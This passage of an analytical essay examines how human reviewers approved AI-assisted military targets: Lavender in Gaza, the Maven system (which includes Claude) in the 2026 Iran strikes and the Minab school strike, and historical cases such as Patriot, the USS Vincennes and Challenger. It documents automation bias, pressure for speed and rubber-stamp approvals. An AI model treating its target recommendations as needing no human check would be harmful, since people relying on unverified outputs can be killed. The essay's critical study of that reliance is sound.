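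Two people told the newspaper that at the start of the war the army also began requiring only one piece of intelligence from a human source to support a Lavender prediction, instead of two. If each piece independently exposed half of the wrong names, then of 3,700 people marked by mistake, two pieces would leave 925 on the list and one would leave 1,850. Checking only for sex would leave every man on it. One person familiar with the work thought it acceptable in wartime to halve the checks. "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work," the person said. This criticism is more persuasive than it would be from someone who opposed the system altogether, because the speaker accepted the need for speed and still thought the army had gone too far.

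The soldier who reported the uncorroborated attacks in the Gaza division also described how his unit used software to estimate how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated a district's current population from the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that by its usual population. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The soldier was stunned by how simple this was, since the method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. If the software gave every building its district's average, it would also have shown green for a full building in a mostly empty district, and a commander who saw only the light could not have known that the building was full.

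The army told the newspaper that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. That may well be true, but B. also signed off on his targets, so a sign-off does not by itself show careful review.

### What commanders decided and what reviewers did

Commanders allowed strikes on junior militants in their homes and decided how much evidence a target needed and how many civilians a strike could kill. Two officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the number started at 15, dropped to five after a week and later rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior militant commanders.

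The number of civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a junior militant has more support than most of the testimony. The *Washington Post* cites the Israeli human rights group Breaking the Silence, which put it at about 15 based on numerous soldiers' testimonies, and the *New York Times*, which put it at 20. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the *Post* that in 2014 the ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually.

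A fixed allowance for civilian deaths also affects who gets a chance to refuse a strike. In US practice, a high estimate of civilian harm can pass the decision to someone more senior. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American campaign against the Islamic State, said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command. For a low-level commander, the permitted number was typically zero. A., an officer in a target operation room, said that in Gaza the Israeli army could kill 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant without special permission.

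The reviewers worked within these limits. They confirmed that a target was male, and someone checked that the expected civilian deaths did not exceed the allowance. The five-hour cases show that some vetting was more thorough. It is less clear who lowered Lavender's threshold on slow days, because B. did not name them or the people who shouted.

Some officers went further than anyone had asked them to. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. It made sense to him at the time, but he later called it a serious decision and said that such decisions were not made at high levels. Commanders had created the demand for attacks, but they did not choose those 1,200 people, so the rules from above are not solely to blame.

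### Trust, obedience or speed

Some of the testimony does describe trust in the machine. B. said that Lavender had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His worry was reasonable, since a human analyst bent on revenge might have made worse choices. But the officers also knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and they accepted this error rate, as the army already had. One said, "you know that statistically it's fine." Automation bias does not describe this well, because these reviewers had no duty to look at the evidence.

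Obedience explains more of it, since the army told officers to adopt the lists and pressed them for more names, but they were mostly obeying a general policy. The officers say little about doubting a particular target and staying silent because a superior wanted it approved, as an analyst might who suspects that what a colonel calls missile launchers are farm trucks. Several doubted the method, such as its loose definition of a militant or its reliance on phones. Officers who refused targets may have had less reason to speak to journalists, or may not have met one.

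The best-supported explanation is the organisation's demand for volume and speed. Before the war, the organisation judged staff by the number of targets. During the war, it dropped checks to save time and lowered the threshold when names ran short. This demand also explains why the officer added 1,200 people without an order. He had come to see a fall in the number of attacks as a problem he should fix, and was not relying on a score or obeying a particular superior.

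An officer under pressure to approve more targets could still have dropped a doubtful name without much reducing the day's total. C., another of the officers, said that if one strike fell through, nobody minded, because another 36,000 people were waiting. But the procedure gave officers no way to find out which names were doubtful.

Reviewers could still hold back when a commander's rule required it. B. said that when the army cut the permitted number of civilian deaths to five, attacks became "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The officers and the software had not changed since the week before, and presumably neither had the pressure for targets. The lower limit stopped strikes because it gave officers a reason to refuse that nobody could treat as disloyalty or delay. They had no comparable rule for refusing a strike when the man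 targeted might not be a militant.

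## Approving targets at speed in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets and hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. No American officer appears to have publicly described approving those targets, as B. described his 20 seconds in Gaza. The Pentagon has investigated the school strike but has not published its findings, so most evidence about it comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

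### Maven as a workflow

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. According to Air Force Times, the software combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents.

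In Maven, a detection, such as a shape in a satellite image, becomes a proposed target if an officer accepts it. The proposed target then passes between staff who add intelligence, match it with a weapon and send it to a commander for approval. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in a video in March. Lyngaas quotes him as saying that staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

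A single workflow has advantages. Staff who retype coordinates in eight systems can make a mistake each time. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. But moving a detection by hand made somebody look at it. When every desk works from one shared record, a wrong label entered at the start reaches the lawyer and the commander unchanged.

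Users also need to know where the software is weak, and its makers may be unable to tell them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that an Anthropic official worried most that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using it.

### Twenty people doing the work of two thousand

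The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell of over 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* applies the same numbers to the war with Iran. But CSET studied one corps before that war, so its finding does not show how many people chose targets in Iran.

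Much of the other 1,980 people's work was presumably clerical, and software does it better, but some of it was checking. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says that the traditional "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers. An imagery specialist who measures a building to choose the right bomb may notice a playground beside it without being asked to look for one. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists checks that US forces had adopted in recent years, including using several intelligence sources and having teams advise on the civilians living nearby.

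A staff of 20 can do all this for a few targets a day, but not for a thousand. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts handled 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time for analysis, weapon matching, legal advice and approval. A staff of 2,000 on the same shifts would have 24 person-hours for each target.

CSET's comparison also measures output, not mistakes. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts. The software may have improved since, and people can correct its labels. At those rates, though, Maven would misidentify about 40 of every 100 objects, compared with about 16 for analysts, and a much smaller staff would have to catch the errors.

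### A thousand targets in a day

Retired General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who led Central Command before the war, said the command had built a system that could attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each.

Unlike B.'s 20 seconds, that figure does not measure how long anybody spent on a review. Several officers can approve targets in parallel, and 20 of them would have had 29 minutes per target. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets long before. The Revolutionary Guards' base next to the Minab school would have been a deliberate target, according to former military leaders who spoke to Albergotti. They think it probably came from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. If so, an approval on the day might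 have relied on weeks of careful work, or on a file that nobody had opened for years.

It is also unclear what role AI played in the thousand targets. NDTV gives the figure as the number of targets US forces struck. Tech Brew writes that Maven helped pick and prioritise about 1,000, while The Decoder writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly that many. None of these accounts shows how many targets the system found by itself, since software can also rank targets that people chose years earlier.

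The pace seems to have dropped after the first day. In a sworn declaration, Stanley said that the military had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If that count includes the first day's strikes, the next three days averaged about 330 targets each, a third of the first day's total. One would expect a drop of that size if staff had built up a large target list before the war and used much of it at once. If so, the reviewers most needed time in the weeks before the war to check whether the old entries were still accurate.

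### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Military Times, a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had its own website.

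Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the first morning of the war, while children were in class. Counts of the dead differ:

- Drop Site News, an investigative outlet that interviewed parents, teachers and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, as WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports. Amnesty gives the same total and the same number of children.
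- In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at 175 or more.
- Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.
- In November, Iranian state television gave 168 as the total, including 123 children, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

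Some reports give 168 as the number of children who died, and others give it as the total number of deaths. It fits the independent counts much better as a total, and some reports may have mistaken that total for the number of children. Recent counts of dead children range from 120 to 123.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school and claimed that Iran also had Tomahawks. Several munitions experts told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore that it has none (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). By 11 March, a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces carried out the strike.

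### An analyst's note and a warning in the database

At least one American analyst noticed years earlier that the site had changed. Officials told Bloomberg that analysts recorded remarks about it in 2019, in a system not connected to the main target database. The main database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The objection never reached anyone who could remove the target, so nobody had to overrule it.

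Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst's warning. Kaine (2026) also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what review must follow. He did not say how many times the school was revalidated. If it was revalidated several times, and each review started from the existing classification, the reviews may have formed an information cascade based on one old record.

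CNN reported in July that database records of Iranian targets had carried alerts saying the information was old and needed rechecking, according to three people familiar with the decisions. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the three people gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

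Analysts had updated mobile and high-threat targets first, such as missile launchers, and had not reached many fixed sites when the war began. This order was sensible because a launcher can move or fire within the hour. But a building stays where it is, so commanders lose less by waiting a few days to strike it, and attacking it on an old record is the hardest to justify. The best argument against waiting is surprise. Officials told Bloomberg that the plan was to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and IRGC naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz were high on the list.

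Rechecking the targets would have taken time, but probably not months. Asharq Al-Awsat's *قادة أميركيون تجاهلوا تحذيرات استخباراتية قبل ضربة أصابت مدرسة في إيران*, an Arabic summary of CNN's report, says that thousands of targets still needed updating when Trump ordered the attack. If 3,000 records had each needed an hour of an analyst's time, fifty analysts working 12-hour shifts would have finished in five days. The United States chose when to start this war, which weakens any appeal to urgency. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished targets that appear in combat from those planned in advance, telling Bloomberg, "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing."

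It is unclear which imagery of the site the staff used. NDTV relays a *New York Times* report that it was seven years old and did not show the school. Imagery from 2019 should have shown the school, because a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. Either the staff's imagery was older, as CNN's sources say much of the intelligence was, or it showed the school and the staff did not recognise it. Newer imagery would have solved only the first problem.

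### What is known about AI's part

Albergotti reported in March that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike. His sources said that people had built the target list and missed the changes at the site, and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. He argued that AI might have prevented the mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. He is right that the false classification came from people. The rest of his case is weaker because it compares what AI could have done with what people did, and nobody seems to have used AI to check the site.

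Albergotti writes that people usually review targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. As with optional vetting, reviewers have no reason to request the comparison when the file labels the target an "IRGC facility."

Bloomberg reported in September that AI had played a larger part. The site had been entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Such reliance is a form of automation bias.

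A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Palantir has since reportedly changed its software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The change suggests that Maven did not do this reliably before, even though some of its users were counting on it.

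Bloomberg's account and CNN's can both be true. Commanders may have dismissed the databases' warnings while staff at other desks took the lack of a warning in Maven as reassurance. The remedy depends heavily on whether the database alerts also appeared on Maven's screens, which is not public. A better alert would help reviewers who never saw one, but it would do little to stop commanders who saw the alert and went ahead. Excessive trust in the machine does not explain why those commanders went ahead.

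The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. It is also not known whether the people who over-relied on Maven handled this target.

Little is known about who reviewed the target. Officials told Bloomberg that no specialist in preventing civilian harm looked at the site before the strike. The rules did not require such a review, and Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. No published account names the commander who approved the strike, describes what a legal adviser saw, or confirms that the usual check in the 48 hours before a strike took place.

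### An investigation without a published result

According to a US official quoted by Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the crews that carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version in April.

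The report then stayed with Central Command. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that by early July leaders had still not ordered the last of three standard stages of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. One source said that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025. That year, such a review by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had destroyed Iran's programme, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Whatever the reason, analysts who saw Kruse lose his job may hesitate to report unwelcome findings.

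Secrecy can also weaken the review of later targets. Cohen's sources said that only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A ceasefire in April ended the main campaign, but US forces have continued smaller strikes on Iran. An official described a strike on Qeshm Island on 17 November as self-defence, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026). Officers who review these lightly restricted strikes especially need whatever the investigators learned.

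In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence." Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

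By October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the US report would not come out before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials described the work as nearly complete, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was continuing. A House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, so the deadline would not start while the investigation remained officially open. As of late November, after the elections, the report does not appear to have been published.

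### Where the demand for speed came from

The Pentagon had asked for speed long before the war. In its 2023 strategy for adopting AI, it named "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal. In its 2026 AI strategy, it called for an "AI-first" fighting force, with workflows and operational concepts redesigned around what AI can do. In its revised targeting manual of April 2026, it also expected a faster tempo. As reported, none of these documents includes an instruction to skip a check. But a workflow designed around the speed of software leaves little room for the slower work that only people can do, unless somebody sets time aside for it.

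Direct pressure came in the last weeks before the attack. CNN found that senior Pentagon officials pressed Central Command to supply targets quickly before and during the war, which increased the pressure on analysts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Officials also told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise the target list. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, as saying during the second week of the war that commanders faced "a greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

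A former senior military official who worked on AI in combat told Washington Technology that demand for targets grows as any war goes on. He said that after about two weeks, forces are working through their prepared list, and commanders start asking, "how fast can you generate targets?" The Israeli air force had reached that point in earlier wars in Gaza.

The Minab strike does not fit this pattern because it came on the first day, when the prepared list was longest. Demand for targets seems to cause different problems as a war goes on. At the start, staff have plenty of targets but too little time to recheck them, so old mistakes survive. Later they run short and may accept weaker evidence for new targets, as B. said the Israeli army did on slow days. A force that adds reviewers only once its list runs low would add them too late to catch the old mistakes.

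The demand for speed is also the best-supported of the three causes of deference in this case. CNN's sources said it was why commanders set the alerts aside, and officials cited by Bloomberg independently described the same demand, along with too much trust in Maven. Obedience is harder to separate from the demand for speed, because the commanders had superiors who wanted targets, and a general who delays a president's war to recheck a naval base also takes a personal risk. But no published account describes an officer who doubted the Minab target in February and kept quiet.

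### Whether approval shows control

The Pentagon responds that people make the decisions and remain responsible for them. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told senators. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, described AI as a way to sift data quickly. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes his 11 March statement that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use rests "with the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself."

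Clear responsibility is useful because it stops a commander from blaming Palantir and gives investigators somebody to question. Gary Corn, a former legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an inquiry would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. But that inquiry would come after people had died. Everything the Pentagon says about human decisions could be true of Minab, where a human presumably approved the target and the commander was responsible throughout.

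On 16 September, witnesses made a similar point to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement before a strike.

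The commission opened the hearing with a case in which a soldier did exercise judgment. In Kirkuk in 2004, an Army squad leader named Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the evidence himself, and his order took effect at once. He had very little time, perhaps much less than 86 seconds, so a quick decision can be a good one. The staff who handled the Minab file may have had longer, but their record was years out of date.

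Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked the commission to consider whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards, not only how autonomous the system is. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI played a part, which the law does not now require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against treating AI as the source of every problem, since it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. He asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. On the first day, one school was hit by mistake among roughly 1,000 targets, a known error rate of 0.1 percent. The true rate could be much higher, because reporters are far more likely to discover a mistake that kills more than a hundred children than one that destroys an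 empty warehouse.

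## How unit culture decides whether the machine is questioned

Officers who review targets in wartime bring habits from training and quieter postings about when to question a machine and what a signature means. These habits vary between organisations. For example, the US Army and Navy taught the crews of two air-defence systems different attitudes to automation, although the systems work in much the same way.

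### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot, a land-based missile battery, and the Navy's Aegis, a combat system aboard warships, both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares their operating modes. In either system, operators can identify radar contacts themselves or leave that to the software. They can also let the software pick out threats and wait for a human to order the shot, or let it fire unless a human stops it. When the software waits for an order, the operator is in much the same position as an officer reviewing an AI target recommendation.

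Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time. Critics of Patriot training said it relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each contact and taught them that the equipment could fail.

Scepticism about equipment does not necessarily make a crew slower to fire. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual on "identification friend or foe", the radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a challenge with a code. The manual warned that this equipment might be faulty, but it also told crews that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

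### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably stopped them all, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

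The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would concern friendly aircraft. A crew would therefore be seriously mistaken to trust every alarm, even though the software classified almost every flight correctly.

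Besides the problems with training, the Board found that the identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. Even a more sceptical crew would have had few ways to check a doubtful classification. Still, Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. The crew had the authority to refuse, but their training had given them little practice in doing so.

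According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, an Army Research Laboratory team that studied the Patriot shootdowns mainly recommended that the Army redesign the system's automation to give operators effective control and reconsider how much expertise a crew needs. Both changes are needed, because an operator who gains more control without more expertise may simply confirm whatever the screen shows.

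### The USS Vincennes

The Navy's best-known Aegis accident appears to involve the opposite error. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The main evidence is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

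The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor selected it on his console to read its transponder code. But the device that read the codes did not follow the aircraft automatically, and for almost 90 seconds it stayed set to the area near the airport. It picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and the sailor announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. A colleague then labelled the contact "F-14" on the large screen in the ship's combat centre, which made the sailor's mistake look like information from the system itself.

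In the last minute before the captain fired, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show that it was climbing the whole time. The large screen could not display altitude, but individual consoles could. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the false report without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

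Here a senior officer deferred to a petty officer, the reverse of the usual pattern. The investigators concluded that the petty officer saw the officer in charge of the air-defence watch as inexperienced and weak, and took the lead himself. In a crew that relies on trusted colleagues, the most insistent of them can gain authority beyond his rank. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but nobody followed it up.

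The captain also asked his superior, an admiral on another ship, to agree to the attack. The admiral agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Because the admiral had no usable data link and could not verify the captain's report, his approval gave the decision more authority without adding any evidence.

Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit the situation they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend.

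### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Lauren Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew failed to recognise this. She and her co-authors repeat the claim about identification in a later study of West Point cadets. The Navy's evidence supports the claim that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but not the claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian.

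Aegis recorded the code that air traffic control had assigned to the airliner. Both civilian and military aircraft could send codes of that type, and Iranian military aircraft had done so before. An operator, following procedure, had first classed the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". He added that the sensors had given no clear sign that the contact was not an F-14.

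The data were still more accurate than the crew's reports. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. The crew believed one misleading reading from their equipment and then ignored several accurate ones. But they did not overrule a correct identification, because Aegis never made one. This makes the case a weaker example of algorithm aversion than people often suppose.

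The effect of the false altitude report is uncertain. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since a hostile aircraft at that height could still have attacked.

A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. Some of the crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle, but it shows that the evidence allowed a different conclusion. The officer directing the Sides' weapons, however, did not recall hearing about a pilgrim flight, and the published findings record no warning from the Sides to the Vincennes that the aircraft might be an airliner.

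Crist gave the air-warfare officer a mild letter of censure for not making sure his reports to the captain were accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, partly because the public attention would turn a private lesson into a punishment, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Withdrawing the letter was humane to an officer who had seconds to act under fire, but it also removed a formal signal to other officers that the Navy expected them to check what they reported.

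Two services and a handful of accidents are not enough evidence to show which attitude is safer, particularly as Patriot crews were expecting missiles and the Vincennes crew was expecting aircraft. But neither attitude led crews to make the specific check that was needed. An officer who is told only to trust or distrust a system still does not know which number to look at before firing.

### Signing for work that nobody has done

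Officers can also learn to treat a check as paperwork. In *Lying to Ourselves*, a US Army War College study, Wong and Gerras (2015) conclude that untruthfulness is surprisingly common in the US military and that the institution encourages and approves much of it.

The problem begins when headquarters orders more than units can do and then requires them to certify that they have done it all. In 2002 Wong compared the Army's mandatory training with the time company commanders had for it, and found 297 days of required training but only 256 days available. Even a commander who used every available day would have to report the failure every year, probably alone, or sign the certification like everyone else. The superior who receives it has often been a company commander too, and has good reason to know that it cannot be true.

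Officers speak of this as "checking the box" or giving headquarters what it wants, and seldom call it lying. Wong and Gerras's examples include adjusting a trusted sergeant's weight on an evaluation and writing off a shipping container of surplus sunglasses. As a result, they say, leaders become "ethically numb", a phrase quoted in War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves*.

The false reporting went beyond trivial matters and extended to battlefield reports, according to RallyPoint's *Army's paradox*, a commentary on the study. Approving a strike is still very different from fudging an inventory, and most officers would surely take the strike more seriously. The commentary also notes that some readers thought the study unfair to the officer corps. Wong and Gerras relied largely on what officers told them, so they cannot say how often officers sign falsely. They also concede that the habit may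 be very old and common in most large bureaucracies.

Patriot crews fell into a similar pattern after the 2003 shootdowns, when the Army already knew it needed better operators. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that crews preparing for a test of new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 were completing their training events without meeting the performance objectives, so a count of completed events would have made the training look effective.

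A rule requiring careful review of every AI recommendation could also lead officers to sign for reviews they haven't properly done. Suppose a cell receives 200 recommendations a day, and each proper review takes 15 minutes. Four officers working ten hours each can review 160. If headquarters expects 200 signatures, Wong and Gerras's findings give it good reason to expect that it will get them. The log will not show which 40 targets the officers skipped, or whether they rushed through all 200 instead.

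### Practical drift

Units can also abandon a rule gradually, without anybody deciding to. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, explained the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) by "practical drift", in which units' practice slowly moves away from the written rules.

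Each unit adapts the rules to its own work. This causes little trouble while units rarely depend on one another, but it becomes dangerous when they suddenly do, because each expects the others to be following the rules as written. In northern Iraq, fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters had long been entering before the sweep. Their crews used a transponder code meant for flights outside the zone. The crew of the radar aircraft that oversaw the area had come to regard the helicopters as largely somebody else's responsibility.

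The lead F-15 pilot, a captain, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and asked his wingman, a lieutenant colonel, to confirm. The wingman replied only that he saw two aircraft, and the lead pilot took this as agreement. A captain has reason to assume that a lieutenant colonel would correct him, while the lieutenant colonel may hesitate to interfere with the pilot leading the flight.

Target review can drift in the same way if analysts and legal advisers gradually come to rely on each other's checks. Each shortcut saves time and looks harmless to the person who takes it, but together they can mean that nobody has checked a target.

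### Normalisation of deviance

People can also stop recognising a warning while following every procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier shuttle flights, rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown unexpected damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle came back safely. Damage that had once been alarming became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

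The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence. The engineers could not quantify the danger, and the company's managers reversed the recommendation. Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the safety rules, which is why nobody noticed how far their standards had moved. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

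Commanders may have stopped taking alerts on old Iranian target records seriously in a similar way. No published account reports how often they had set such alerts aside before the strike on the school in Minab, but if they had done so many times and heard of no harm, the alerts would have come to seem routine. Targeting staff would also find it harder than the shuttle engineers to notice such a change, because the engineers could inspect recovered boosters after a flight, while staff who approve a strike may never learn who was in the building.

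### Talon Anvil and the self-defence label

A unit can avoid a review procedure without changing it. In December 2021 the *New York Times* reported on Talon Anvil, a small, secret US strike cell that directed attacks on the Islamic State in Syria between 2014 and 2019. Former officials told the newspaper that the cell labelled strikes as self-defence even when no friendly troops were in immediate danger, which let it attack quickly with little outside review. The newspaper had earlier quoted an Air Force officer's estimate that by late 2018 the task force in charge of the ground war was claiming self-defence for about 80 percent of the strikes it called in.

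The self-defense label is meant for emergencies. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Lawfare, 2022) explains that the standing rules let US forces defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The joint targeting manual doesn't explicitly cover self-defense strikes, because troops under fire may have no time even for the shortened review used for dynamic targets. The article concludes that the reporting was disturbing because units had routinely avoided the targeting process, not because the process had failed. Better reviewers would not have helped, because these strikes never reached them.

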